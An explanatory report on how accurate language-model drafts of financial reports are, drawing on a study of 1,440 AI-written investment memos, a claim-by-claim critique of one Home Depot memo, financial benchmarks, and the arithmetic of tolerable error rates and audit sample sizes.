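# Reliability of Financial Reports Drafted by Language Models: Checking Facts and Human Review Before Release

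## What is being drafted, and what counts as an error

A financial report combines figures with prose that explains what a company sold and earned, how that compares with a year earlier, and why it changed. Until recently, accountants, analysts and investor-relations staff wrote the prose themselves, using spreadsheets and the previous period's text. Many now give the tables and documents to a language model, a program that generates text in response to instructions, and start from its draft. The draft is usually fluent even when its figures are wrong, so someone has to check which statements are correct before the report is released.

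How common this is depends on what one counts. Malhotra (2026), in *Too Much AI, Too Soon*, puts active use of AI in finance at 75% in 2026, up from 30% in 2024, but drafting reports is only one part of that. In published company disclosures the trace was still faint in 2024, when AI accounted for at most 4.5% of new text according to CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention*. Trust has grown more slowly than use. Bacudo (2026), in *CFOs spend 26% of time checking AI outputs, survey finds*, reports on a survey of 270 finance leaders at large US companies, all of whom used AI somewhere in their work. Only 5% trusted it to produce a board-ready report without human review. (The survey comes from Datarails, which sells software to finance departments.)

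### The documents, and how much rides on them

Internal management summaries are at the low end. Each is a page or two for a department head or the board on how the month went. Readers can ask the finance team what a number means, and the team can correct an error in next month's summary. Client commentary, typically a fund manager's quarterly letter about a portfolio, goes outside the firm, and the client seldom has the tables behind it.

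Investment memos are more closely tied to decisions, since people read them in order to buy, sell or lend. For *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about public companies. The specification was fairly typical of the genre. Each memo had to contain 900 to 1,200 words and a short table of metrics, starting with an overall view, then covering recent results and risks, and ending with a conclusion. Even memos this short contain many claims to check. The researchers' software extracted an average of 48 to 63 per memo, depending on the agent.

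A company announces its quarterly or annual results in an earnings release, which reaches the whole market at once. Cooley's *10 AI-Friendly Drafting Pointers for Earnings Release Drafters* recommends keeping to a consistent order, such as results, then the factors behind them, then the outlook.

The stakes are highest in the narrative parts of the filings that listed companies must submit under securities law, because investors rely on these passages and can sue over them. In the United States, the main filings are the annual Form 10-K and the quarterly Form 10-Q. They include the management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), in which executives explain the results, and a section on risk factors. *Using generative artificial intelligence in corporate narrative reporting* (Chiu, 2025) describes narrative reporting as covering matters such as strategy, risk and the company's prospects, which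 are hard to quantify under accounting standards.

Companies have begun to let models draft parts of their financial reports. According to Maurer's *AI Is Co-Writing Financial Reports. Here's Why That Matters*, the chipmaker ON Semiconductor used to ask a model for one paragraph at a time but by late 2025 was asking for whole sections, mostly ones with few numbers. But in an informal poll at a finance executives' event in April 2025, 57% of respondents said they did not use generative AI for external reporting at all. *Your Precocious Intern* (2025), a British guide to AI in corporate reporting by Falcon Windsor and Insig AI, allows models to draft routine disclosure but reserves opinion, narrative analysis and forward-looking statements for people. Taken literally, that rule excludes much of an MD&A, which is where ON Semiconductor has been extending the model's use.

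Ranking the documents this way oversimplifies a little, because people copy sentences from one document to another. A line from an internal summary may turn up in the earnings release and then in the 10-Q, and whoever copies it may assume that someone has already checked it.

### From data to release

The model drafts from a source bundle, a fixed set of tables and documents, and others check the draft against the same bundle. In the memo study, the bundle for one company and quarter typically held the 10-Q or 10-K, the earnings release, a short file describing the period and the contents, and any available slides, financial supplements or call transcripts. Luo and colleagues excluded web search, market prices, analyst reports and files from other quarters. They also ranked the documents, so that filings and earnings releases took priority when two figures conflicted.

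The bundle needs to stay the same during drafting and checking. If the model can search the web while it drafts but the checker cannot, a true sentence based on a web source will look unsupported. If someone swaps in a newer spreadsheet halfway through, a figure that was correct when drafted can contradict the new spreadsheet.

Companies tag the figures in their financial statements using a machine-readable format called XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). The tags identify each figure's concept, period and unit, so a program can look up revenue for a given year in dollars without parsing a sentence. They help much less with prose, because most of management's discussion and analysis (MD&A) in a US filing is untagged.

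The automatic checks that follow a model's draft can be quite simple. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), a study of AI-written investment-banking presentations, describes a check that compares wording with a register of approved figures. In its example, the register shows a company's net debt rising from 2.53 to 2.99 times its earnings, so the check blocks a slide title that describes the ratio as falling.

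Then a person reviews the draft. Embark, an accounting consultancy, argues that this person needs to know the accounting, as well as notice awkward sentences, and should trace the draft's wording back to the underlying records. Finally, a named person signs off by recording approval of the report for release. Software makers assume this step will happen. Anthropic's published templates for financial agents, which Luo and colleagues examined, describe every output as "staged for human sign-off". The main reason for sign-off is accountability. As Falcon Windsor and Insig AI put it, nobody can hold a tool to account for what it produces, so the directors stay answerable.

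### Claims and errors in a worked example

Take an invented wholesaler whose source bundle contains only these figures, in millions of dollars:

| | This year | Last year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 412.6 | 380.2 | up 8.5% |
| Operating profit | 49.5 | 51.3 | down 3.5% |
| Operating margin | 12.0% | 13.5% | down 1.5 percentage points |

Operating margin is operating profit divided by revenue. Revenue grew and operating profit shrank, so costs grew faster than revenue, rising about 10.4%. Suppose a model drafts this: "Revenue rose 8.5% to $412.6 million. Operating profit rose 3.5%. Operating margin fell 1.5%, reflecting higher freight costs."

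A claim is one checkable statement in a report. This draft has five: the growth in revenue, its level, the change in profit, the change in margin, and the cause. The way a report is divided into claims is partly a convention, and it affects any error rate per claim. In a memo about the retailer Home Depot, the tagging software that Luo and colleagues used put five figures into a single claim, and the checker labelled it partially verified because three of the five matched.

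A contradicted claim conflicts with evidence in the source bundle for the same company, period, measure and unit. For example, "Operating profit rose 3.5%" is contradicted if the source table shows that it fell 3.5%. A checker that only searched the table for "3.5%" would pass the sentence.

The margin sentence has a subtler error, in its unit. A move from 13.5% to 12.0% is a fall of 1.5 percentage points, or about 11% of the original margin, whereas a fall of 1.5% would have left the margin at roughly 13.3%. Many people write this loosely and many readers would guess what was meant, but the claim is still contradicted because the unit is part of it. Whether the error could change a reader's decision is a separate question, that of materiality.

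The conditions about company, period, measure and unit keep correct figures from being counted as errors. A quarterly figure can differ from an annual one without contradicting it, and operating cash flow can differ from free cash flow, which also subtracts capital spending. The same conditions also expose errors that number-matching misses. The Home Depot memo, in a section on the latest quarter, gives sales of building materials as $52.8 billion, but the company's total net sales for that quarter were $39.7 billion. The building materials figure must therefore cover a longer period, presumably the full year. The automatic checker matched one of the two figures in the memo's sentence and labelled the claim partially verified.

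A report can also contradict itself. The wholesaler's draft would do this if it printed the table directly under the sentence about rising profit. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) sorts errors in financial documents into 15 types, including one for conflicting statements like these and another for missing figures.

The freight explanation is an unsupported claim, meaning a checkable claim that the source bundle neither confirms nor contradicts. The wholesaler's table has no line for freight, though the explanation may well be true. If someone in the logistics department can confirm it, the evidence should go into the bundle and the sentence can stay. Otherwise the sentence should come out. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists invented causes, which it calls "causal fabrication", among ten types of error in summaries of financial texts, together with wrong numbers,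 flipped negations and dropped qualifiers.

Studies differ on whether an unsupported claim is an error, which makes their numbers hard to compare. *From Tokens to Semantics* counts any claim that the source contradicts or fails to support as a hallucination. Luo and colleagues label contradicted claims "refuted" and unsupported ones "unverified", and include only the refuted ones in their error rate. (They have another label for statements that can't be checked directly, such as the view that a company's quarter was "constructive".) The wholesaler's draft has three errors in five claims by the broader count and two by the narrower one. The narrower count is cleaner, but it can miss serious problems. A practitioner found that some memos presented events from after the reporting period as established fact, and Luo and colleagues warn that such claims may be labeled only "unverified" even when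 the memo's whole outlook depends on them.

People make these errors too. In *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up*, Slack-Jorgensen (2025) summarises the same newspaper reporting about ON Semiconductor and says that Hewlett Packard Enterprise was already using AI for first drafts of its filings. Maurer's article contradicts this claim about time, because it describes the company as still getting ready to do so.

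An omission is a fact that the reader needs and the sources contain, but the report leaves out. Suppose the wholesaler's draft had read, "Revenue rose 8.5% to $412.6 million, and operating profit came to $49.5 million." Every claim agrees with the table, and a reader would conclude that the year went well. Checking the draft claim by claim cannot find the omission, because the missing fact has no sentence to check. The reviewer has to start from the sources and look for what the draft left out, which requires judging what the reader needs. Chiu notes that investors can sue over omissions as well as misstatements.

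Some errors fall under two of these headings. The Home Depot memo lists growth in comparable sales (roughly, sales at stores that were also open a year earlier) as "not disclosed", although the earnings release gives an increase of 0.8%. The memo both contradicts the source and omits the number.

Some evidence suggests that AI drafting makes text vaguer without making it false. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes an analysis of more than five million sentences from the risk-factor sections of US filings between 2019 and 2024. Sections with more AI-generated text were easier to read, but more standardised and less specific to the company. This is a correlation, and we can't know what the same companies would have written without AI. Still, losing specific details from a risk section is close to omitting information, and it is hard to catch.

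### When the sources are wrong

All these definitions measure a draft against its source bundle. Suppose the wholesaler's accounts department left a $2.0 million invoice out of this year's costs. True operating profit is then $47.5 million, a fall of 7.4%. A draft that gives $49.5 million and a fall of 3.5% would be false but would pass every grounding check (a test of whether a claim follows from the source bundle), while a draft that gave the true figure would fail.

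Luo and colleagues state that their "verified" label means only consistency with the selected documents. Official documents can differ in timing, accounting basis and scope, and companies sometimes amend them. After an amendment, a memo that was faithful to the original filing is out of date.

A language model cannot easily detect any of this. Falcon Windsor and Insig AI warn that generative tools cannot distinguish good data from bad and advise companies to use them only where the data are reliable. The title of Konstantinidis (2026), *An AI-generated P&L is only as good as the data beneath it*, makes the same point about profit and loss statements. Embark extends the point from figures to explanations, since the model has nothing accurate to draft from if the accountants never clearly documented the judgement behind a number. Better grounding checks do not fix this problem, which has to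 be corrected in the bookkeeping and the controls around it.

### What "minimal revision" can mean

People who say that an AI draft needs minimal revision may mean different kinds of work. An editor may change wording, order and tone but leave every claim as it was, or may correct a few facts. In the wholesaler's first draft, the editor has to change "rose" to "fell" and a percent sign to "percentage points", and either find a source for the freight costs or remove them. Typing these corrections takes seconds, but finding them means checking all five claims, including the two that were right. The finance leaders in Bacudo's report spent an average of 26% of their working day verifying or correcting AI output, and a count of changed words would show little of that work.

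The draft that left out the fall in profit may need rewriting, even though it contains no false statement. It presents the company as growing, but the table shows that sales rose while profit fell.

*BankerToolBench* (2026) uses a more explicit scale. In it, 21 investment bankers rated AI-made work on five levels, from "Unusable (must redo)" through major rework, moderate edits and light edits to "Sendable as-is". Work in the top two levels counted as acceptable. Light edits are polishing and minor changes, while moderate edits include some substantive fixes. It isn't obvious which level applies when "rose" must be changed to "fell", because the edit is only one word but reverses the finding.

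*FinReportBench* (Tang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which experts could regard a report's individual statements as accurate and still consider the whole far from deliverable, because it lacked such things as risk disclosure, proper sourcing and the publisher's identity. The amount of editing is also an ambiguous measure of a draft's quality. ON Semiconductor's finance chief told Maurer that the company's regulatory-reporting manager edits the model's drafts less and less, which could mean that the drafts have improved or that the manager has stopped reading them closely.

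## How often model drafts are wrong, and in what ways

Luo and colleagues checked 1,440 AI-written investment memos against the companies' own documents. The documents contradicted about one claim in 73, but about two memos in five contained at least one contradicted claim. Across the four AI systems, the share of claims that were contradicted (the claim-level error rate) ranged from 1.17% to 1.77%, while the share of memos with at least one contradicted claim (the report-level error rate) ranged from 36.94% to 41.11%. The report-level rate is much higher because each memo makes about fifty claims, and a single contradicted claim is enough for the memo to be counted.

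### Drafting and checking the memos

The researchers chose 30 public companies, three from each of ten sectors, and assembled a source bundle for each company for every quarter from 2023 to 2025, 360 in all. Each system drafted one memo from each bundle. OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) worked through command-line tools in June 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Alibaba's qwen3.8-flash received each whole bundle in a single prompt in August. Because the study compares set-ups, it can't show which underlying model is more accurate.

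Going by the study's cost estimates, each memo condensed a bundle of about 294,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) into a draft of roughly 1,300. The prompt banned outside knowledge, unsupported figures and price targets, and allowed causal explanations only where the sources gave them. If the bundle lacked a piece of information, the system had to write that it was not disclosed. That instruction was sensible, but one of the systems applied it badly.

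A tagging program then split each memo into claims and sorted them by kind, because the kind decides the check. For a current figure, the checker looked for a match in a store of facts extracted from the bundle. For a growth rate it compared the prior-year value or redid the calculation, and for a stated cause it searched the text. Before using any evidence, it tested whether that evidence concerned the same company, period, measure, accounting basis, scope and unit. A mismatch there did not make the claim wrong. Each claim then received one of five labels:

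- Verified: matching evidence supports the material content.
- Partially verified: the central statement holds, but the checker could not establish some value, comparison or qualifier.
- Not applicable: the statement is an opinion or a disclaimer, with no fact to check.
- Unverified: the claim is checkable, but the bundle does not settle it.
- Refuted: matching evidence directly contradicts a material part of the claim.

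| | Codex | Claude | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 22,757 | 17,920 | 17,416 | 19,179 |
| Claims per memo | 63.2 | 49.8 | 48.4 | 53.3 |
| Verified | 47.37% | 37.27% | 45.79% | 44.04% |
| Partially verified | 26.56% | 42.48% | 35.46% | 37.44% |
| Not applicable | 19.11% | 8.40% | 9.67% | 10.62% |
| Unverified | 5.19% | 10.57% | 7.92% | 6.71% |
| Refuted | 1.77% | 1.28% | 1.17% | 1.19% |
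| Memos with a refuted claim | 36.94% | 40.56% | 40.28% | 41.11% |
| Refuted claims per faulty memo | 3.02 | 1.57 | 1.41 | 1.54 |

The checker fully verified fewer than half of each system's claims, so a 1.2% error rate does not mean 98.8% accuracy. For Claude, it verified more claims partially than fully. If unsupported claims also count as errors, the claim-level rate is between 7.0% and 11.9%. Nearly a fifth of Codex's claims were opinions and disclaimers, which no filing could contradict. Excluding such claims raises the rates for contradicted claims alone to between 1.3% and 2.2%.

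Codex has the highest claim-level error rate but the lowest report-level rate, because its errors are concentrated in fewer memos. Twenty-five of its memos contained six or more refuted claims, and no other system had more than one such memo. Much of this seems to come from one repeated error. In 132 of its 402 refuted claims, Codex described something as not disclosed although the bundle contained it. Qwen did this twice, and Claude and DeepSeek never did, although all four had the same instruction. Without those 132 claims, Codex's claim-level rate would be about 1.2%, in line with the other three. These errors are fairly easy to check for, since a reviewer can search a draft for "not disclosed" in a few seconds.

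There is no such shortcut for the remaining refuted claims. Wrong values make up 61% of Codex's total and 75% to 88% of the others'. Wrong growth calculations make up 6% to 25%.

Price made little difference to error rates. At the rates Luo and colleagues used, 360 memos cost about $543 with GPT-5.5, which had a report-level error rate of 37%, and about $16 with Qwen, which had a rate of 41%. With samples this size, a four-point gap could easily be chance.

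### The Home Depot memo against the filing

The study includes the full text of one memo, with a label for each of its 47 claims. Codex wrote the memo about Home Depot's fourth quarter of fiscal 2024, which ended on February 2, 2025. Comparing the memo with the company's own figures shows what the errors look like and how the checker performed.

The memo wrongly states in three sections that growth in comparable sales was not disclosed. It opens by calling its view of the company "constructive" and reporting that sales rose 14.1%. But according to the release in Home Depot's *Form 8-K* (2025), that quarter had 14 weeks and the one a year earlier had 13. The extra week added about $2.5 billion of sales. Without it, sales grew by about 7%, and much of that presumably came from SRS Distribution, which Home Depot had bought in June 2024. Without the comparable increase of 0.8%, which leaves out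 the extra week, a reader could not tell how little the existing stores had grown.

The memo never mentions the extra week. It reports that earnings per share rose 7.1% to $3.02, and the checker correctly verified this. The extra week contributed about $0.30 of that amount, though, so over 13 weeks earnings per share would have been about $2.72, which is 3.5% less than the year before. No label in the scheme can record this omission, even though it reverses the direction of the result. (The memo's own section on risks explains that comparable sales help to separate out "calendar, acquisition, or footprint effects". Codex knew what the number was for.)

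A year later, the same omission would have misled readers in the opposite direction. Home Depot (2026) reported that total sales fell 3.8% in the fourth quarter, which was back to 13 weeks, while comparable sales rose 0.4%.

The memo also mixes reporting periods. Its section on the latest quarter gives sales of $52.8 billion for building materials, $51.8 billion for decor and $48.6 billion for hardlines, each more than the whole company sold in that quarter. These figures are almost certainly annual. They add up to $153.2 billion, and Distribution Strategy Group's *Home Depot Sales Up 4.5% in 2024* (2025) puts the contribution from SRS at $6.4 billion for the year. The total of $159.6 billion is almost exactly the $159.5 billion that the company reported for the full year. The checker labelled all three claims partially verified.

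The table of key metrics repeats the mistake with operating cash flow. It lists $19.8 billion beside the quarter's sales and profit without noting that the figure covers twelve months. The checker labeled the figure "verified", which is a false accept (a wrong claim that a checker passes). The number matches only the full-year cash flow statement in the release.

The memo reports that decor sales fell 0.3%, then contradicts this in the next sentence by stating that "no listed driver declined year over year". The checker found related evidence and labelled the second statement partially verified.

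The checker also raised false alarms, meaning it flagged correct claims as wrong. It twice refuted the memo's figure of $556.90 for sales per retail square foot, which exactly matches the quarterly figure in Home Depot's release. A likely reason is that the release prints the full-year figure, $599.92, in the same row. The checker also labelled three claims that gave the average customer purchase as $89.11 as unverified for lack of matching evidence, although the release includes that figure.

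At least two of the seven claims marked as refuted in this memo are correct, as are three of the four marked as unverified, and at least one of the 14 marked as verified is misleading. One memo can't establish a rate, but the researchers did choose this one as the example to print.

### What the audits leave open

A larger human check gives more reason to trust the refuted label. Reviewers examined 200 refuted claims, 50 from each system, and agreed with the checker on 188 (94%). Most disagreements concerned the period, the definition of a measure, or evidence that was relevant but too weak to contradict the claim. In a separate audit of 500 extracted claims, the tagger marked the boundaries correctly in 96% of cases and kept the memo's meaning in all of them.

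The most important audit for missed errors is unfinished. Luo and colleagues sampled 500 claims that the checker had labelled verified. A simple screen for missing numbers flagged 22 of them, and reviewers examined those and 120 of the rest. The November 2026 preprint has placeholders such as "[Y2]" instead of results, so nobody outside the team can tell how many wrong claims the checker passed. The checker verified 33,878 claims and refuted only 1,063, so if just 1% of the verified claims were wrong, the total of contradicted claims would rise by about a third. Missed errors probably make the published error rates too low.

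The design has other limits. All 1,440 memos came from one prompt, and the count gives a trivial slip the same weight as a wrong profit figure. The researchers say that a refuted claim is a reason to check a memo and does not measure how serious the error is. They also didn't run memos written by human analysts through the same checker, and it's hard to judge how bad a report-level error rate of 40% is without a score for a team of junior analysts.

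### Four kinds of error and where they come from

The labels record whether a claim failed but not how, so the researchers asked an investment practitioner to check individual memos closely against their sources. This review excluded Qwen. Four patterns of error recurred, which the researchers call time, unit, context and concept. The patterns overlap, and nobody counted how often each occurs. The causes suggested below are partly inferred from how financial documents are laid out.

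Time errors involve events or conditions from outside the reporting period. A memo about early 2023 might present something that happened in 2024 as settled fact. The likely cause is that the model's training data included later events. The prompt instructed the systems not to use information from training, but a model cannot reliably separate that information from the text it was given. Rule-based checkers are bad at catching these errors because usually no sentence in the bundle contradicts the later event.

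Period mix-ups like Home Depot's arise more simply, because companies print quarterly and annual figures side by side and sometimes print only the annual ones. Home Depot's release has no cash flow statement for the fourth quarter alone, so a drafter filling in a quarterly table has to label the annual figure clearly, subtract the first nine months from it, or leave the row out. Codex did none of these. Such mistakes are likely to cluster in fourth-quarter memos, because US companies file an annual 10-K instead of a fourth-quarter 10-Q.

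Other evidence suggests that models confuse reporting periods more generally. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 7,500 questions about US filings. Accuracy fell by 18.60% when the questions moved from a single document to several years of one company's filings, and by 14.35% when they moved to comparisons between companies. The researchers link the declines to answers that used the wrong year or company. The amount of text doesn't seem to explain them, because accuracy fell more on questions across years, which drew on an average of 3.0 passages, than on comparisons between companies, which drew on 5.6.

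In a unit error, the source contains the right figure but the memo gets its size or direction wrong, for instance by giving a growth rate the wrong sign. The format of financial tables makes these errors easy to make. The tables state the scale once, in a heading such as "in millions" that may be far from the cell the model is reading. They also show negative numbers in brackets instead of with a minus sign, so a fall of 0.8% appears as "(0.8)".

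In a context error, the model draws on the right document but the wrong place in it. The practitioner found memos in which the model had swapped two adjacent rows of a table of management's forecasts. Such rows can look alike. Home Depot's forecasts for fiscal 2025, for example, list an operating margin of about 13.0% and, on the next line, an adjusted operating margin of about 13.4%. Both figures are real and their labels differ by only one word, so a sentence that swaps them looks normal.

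Concept errors are mix-ups between measures, such as operating cash flow and free cash flow. Home Depot's operating cash flow for fiscal 2024 was $19,810 million, and subtracting capital spending of $3,485 million leaves free cash flow of $16,325 million. By coincidence, its operating cash flow for the following year was also $16,325 million. A checker that looked only for the number could therefore report a match with the wrong measure and the wrong year.

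The study's own checker seems to have reached the right verdict despite a concept error, treating net sales as comparable sales. It labeled the claim that comparable sales were "not disclosed" as refuted, but its record names net sales as the measure found and lists net sales figures as evidence. The label is correct because the quoted passage also includes the 0.8% figure for comparable sales. The same error could lead the checker to refute a true statement that comparable sales were missing if the document gave net sales.

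### Recovering a hidden figure

The memos show what goes wrong when a system chooses which facts to include. Such a system can avoid difficult calculations, so a low error rate may partly reflect easy choices. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed that choice by masking a figure in a sentence from a company's annual report and asking a model to work it out from the tables and the neighbouring sentences. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the kinds of difficulty they found are still useful to know about.

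The sentences came from the MD&A sections of 10-K filings by 453 large US companies. Each model received about 19 tables on average. A hidden figure had to have one correct answer, agree with the tables and be possible to derive from them. To check at scale whether figures could be derived, the researchers kept only those that three leading models all judged answerable. In a trial on 1,124 figures that financial experts had already classified, all three models judged 287 answerable, and the experts had classified 276 of those the same way. As the researchers acknowledge, the filter probably makes the test easier than real work, since it removes the figures on which the models disagreed.

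The remaining 2,406 figures fall into four levels. Direct lookup means copying one cell. A comparative calculation uses one measure at different times, as in revenue growth. A bivariate calculation combines two measures, as in a profit margin. A multivariate calculation needs three or more measures or a chain of steps.

| Accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
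| Direct lookup (1,606 figures) | 91.8% | 97.0% | 91.1% | 34.7% |
| Comparative (635) | 94.0% | 82.6% | 90.4% | 40.9% |
| Bivariate (135) | 96.3% | 94.1% | 77.8% | 53.3% |
| Multivariate (10) | 90.0% | 80.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Overall | 91.9% | 95.6% | 89.2% | 37.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls systematically as the calculations get harder, but their main results don't show this very clearly. Gemini and Llama both did better on bivariate calculations than on lookups. The hardest level has only ten figures, so each one changes the accuracy score by ten percentage points. The difficulty levels are also slightly suspect, because the researchers let the models classify the figures and counted only the votes of models that had answered correctly.

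Claude's score of 82.6% for comparative calculations also looks wrong. Claude's scores by level imply an overall accuracy of about 92%, but the published figure is 95.6%, and the 82.6% is the only single score that could account for the gap. The other three columns match their published overall figures.

The smaller set of 300 figures, which experts classified by hand, is better evidence. Across the same four levels, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.9% on lookups to 87.9%, 72.7% and finally 37.5%, while Claude's fell from 96.2% to 37.5%. The last level has only eight figures, so 37.5% means three right answers. It seems safe to conclude that long chains of calculation gave these models trouble, but the sample is too small to show how much.

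Many of the mistakes were unrelated to arithmetic. Among the most common were errors of scale, in which a model found the right digits but got the magnitude wrong, writing "$150" for $150 million. Correcting these errors alone would have raised Llama's accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%. Gemini had a milder version of the problem, with most of its errors in the unit. It got the value right 97.8% of the time and the unit right 93.1% of the time.

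In one harder case the researchers describe, a property company's filing reports that one of its funds bought a 90% interest in a venture for $20.2 million, and that the venture then bought a shopping centre called Mohawk Commons for $62.1 million. With the $20.2 million hidden, GPT-4.1 and Claude both took 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million. The answer sounds reasonable but is nearly three times the correct figure, because the venture had borrowed most of the purchase price.

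The loan appears only indirectly, in a table showing that the company's share of the debt was $7.2 million and that it owned 18.1% of the property. Gemini divided the first figure by the second to get a total debt of $39.7 million, subtracted that from the purchase price to get $22.4 million, and took 90% of the result to get $20.2 million. It was the only model to get this right, and it was slightly lucky, because the same calculation without intermediate rounding gives $20.1 million, which would have counted as wrong under the scoring rules.

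The $55.9 million answer is more instructive for someone reviewing a draft. It is the correct product of two numbers in the sentence, so a reviewer who redid the multiplication would pass it. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have to know that buyers of shopping centres usually borrow, and then look for the loan.

### Matching statements to a database

*FAITH* gave the model the relevant tables, but in many companies the drafter first has to fetch the data. *FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this step with 1,800 questions about a database of Chinese share prices and company indicators from 2023 to 2025. (Its other two sets of tasks cover correcting errors in text and writing analysis.) The easiest questions involved checking whether a statement matched the database. Others involved applying one of 35 formulas, and the hardest involved applying one of 61 rules of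 the kind analysts use to judge a trend or a ratio.

The average score over 19 models fell from 79.8 for verifying statements to 57.6 for calculation and 50.9 for applying rules. Newer and larger models scored higher but showed the same decline. GPT-5 went from 88.3 to 72.8 to 68.5, and Gemini 3 Pro from 94.3 to 69.9 to 56.8. Besides correctness, the scores reflect whether the model used the right data and returned its answer in a valid format, so they aren't percentages of correct answers.

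On the hardest questions, GPT-5 scored 77.8 for choosing the right fields (the measures a rule needs) but only 64.7 for choosing the right rows (the entries for those measures). That fits the memos, where the numbers are often genuine figures from the wrong period or line.

A model could be good at complicated reasoning and still fail at simple lookups. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 68.9 on calculation but 25.7 on verifying statements. Its verification answers were always in the right format, but it kept retrieving the wrong data. Zhu and colleagues suspect that it added needless steps to a simple lookup. Small models trained specially on financial text did worst. One, DianJin-R1-7B, fell from 65.9 on verification to 6.9 on rules, mostly because it stopped producing usable answers.

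Luo and colleagues propose returning refuted claims to the drafting system, along with the evidence, so that it can revise them, but they haven't tested this. *FinReasoning* provides related evidence from a test in which models had to locate, explain and correct one to three errors planted in long financial texts. It concludes that models can explain errors but struggle to correct them, with explanations scoring between 9.7 and 24.3 points higher than corrections.

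The detailed scores make that conclusion look weaker. Almost all of the gap comes from two of the three measures, which automatically score how close the model's answer is in meaning to a reference answer. The third measure uses language models to judge quality, and its scores for corrections and explanations were almost identical. For factual errors, explanations scored 57.7 and corrections 58.5. The tested models were clearly bad at finding the faulty sentence. On a scale where 100 means flagging every faulty sentence and no others, they averaged 40.0 for factual errors and about 21 for misused terms and broken logic.

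## What error rate a financial report can tolerate

Readers rely on a report as a whole, so a sensible tolerance starts with how many reports may contain an error and how serious the error may be. These limits determine the tolerable error rate per claim, which is very low. If only one 50-claim report in a hundred may contain a contradicted claim, only about one claim in 5,000 can be contradicted. In the memos that Luo and colleagues studied, about one claim in 73 was contradicted.

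### From one claim to a whole report

Suppose that each claim has the same chance p of being wrong, and that an error in one claim makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. One claim is then right with probability 1 − p, two claims are both right with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all n claims in a report are right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the report contains at least one error is therefore

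1 − (1 − p)^n

At an error rate of 1%, a report with 50 claims has a 39% chance of containing an error.

Luo and colleagues give this formula but don't use it to predict their results, because they expect errors to cluster. Putting their figures into the formula shows how strongly the errors cluster.

| | Codex | Claude | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted claims | 1.77% | 1.28% | 1.17% | 1.19% |
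| Claims per memo | 63.2 | 49.8 | 48.4 | 53.3 |
| Faulty memos, predicted | 68% | 47% | 43% | 47% |
| Faulty memos, observed | 36.94% | 40.56% | 40.28% | 41.11% |
| Errors per faulty memo, predicted | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Errors per faulty memo, observed | 3.02 | 1.57 | 1.41 | 1.54 |

The formula is a fair guide for three of the systems but a poor one for Codex, whose errors tended to fall in the same memos. If Codex's errors had been independent, fewer than one of its 360 memos would be expected to contain six or more, but 25 did. This clustering left more memos free of errors than the same number of independent errors would have.

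Some of this clustering is repetition by the drafter (the Home Depot memo contains the same mistake about comparable sales three times) or by the checker, which can refute the same figure twice. But Codex's frequent use of "not disclosed" doesn't explain the whole gap. Without those 132 claims, the formula would still predict that 53% of Codex's memos were faulty, and the observed share could be no higher than 37%.

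Whether or not errors cluster, the claim-level error rate times the number of claims per report equals the report-level error rate times the average number of errors per faulty report. For Codex, both products are about 1.12 errors per memo. Buyers need suppliers to quote the report-level rate as well as the claim-level rate, because an average of 1.12 could come from a few memos with many errors or from small numbers of errors spread across many memos.

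### Working backwards from a target

If P is the share of reports allowed to be faulty and n is the number of claims in a report, solving the formula for the allowed error rate per claim gives p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). The table expresses p as one wrong claim in a given number of claims.

| Claims in the report | 10% of reports faulty | 5% faulty | 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 95 | 1 in 195 | 1 in 1,000 |
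| 50 | 1 in 475 | 1 in 975 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 200 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 20,000 |

The four memo-writing systems would need error rates roughly 60 to 90 times lower to reach one wrong claim in 5,000. The requirement is somewhat looser if errors cluster in the same reports. If faulty reports averaged 1.57 errors each, as Claude's did, one wrong claim in about 3,200 would be enough. At Codex's average of 3.02, one in about 1,700 would be enough, but neither system is close to either rate.

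A reasonable target error rate depends on how many reports go out. A department that writes one summary a month would release a faulty one about every eight years at a 1% error rate, and slightly more than one a year at 10%. An investment firm that issues 1,000 memos a year would release ten faulty ones even at 1%. These rates apply at release, so drafts can have a higher error rate if later checks remove enough of the errors.

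### How much testing a low rate takes

If a system has a true error rate of p, a test of N claims will find no errors with probability (1 − p)^N. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, a company needs to test enough claims, without finding an error, to bring this probability down to 5%. That takes about 3/p claims, or about 15,000 for a rate of one in 5,000.

By the same calculation, about 300 clean reports are needed to show that no more than 1% of reports are faulty. The amount of reading is the same, since 300 reports of 50 claims each contain 15,000 claims. But reports are the safer unit to count, because errors within a report tend to occur together, so the 15,000 claims aren't independent trials.

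A sample of 300 reports is enough only if none of them is faulty. With one faulty report, the company needs about 475 reports to support the same conclusion, and with two it needs about 630. A system with a true error rate of exactly 1% would get through 300 reports without an error only 5% of the time, while one with a true rate of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time. So a system has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass a test of this size.

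Small pilots are weak evidence of a low error rate. After 20 clean reports, the true share of faulty ones could still be as high as 14%. A sales demonstration contains about five good examples, and a system that gets 40% of its memos wrong would still produce five clean ones in a row about 8% of the time.

Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, gives a similar warning about a test of checking. Language models had to decide whether sets of financial statements from 43 large US companies were consistent. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms on the 43 clean sets, but Panda calculates that its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8.2%. (Panda's method is slightly more cautious than the one above, which gives 6.7%.)

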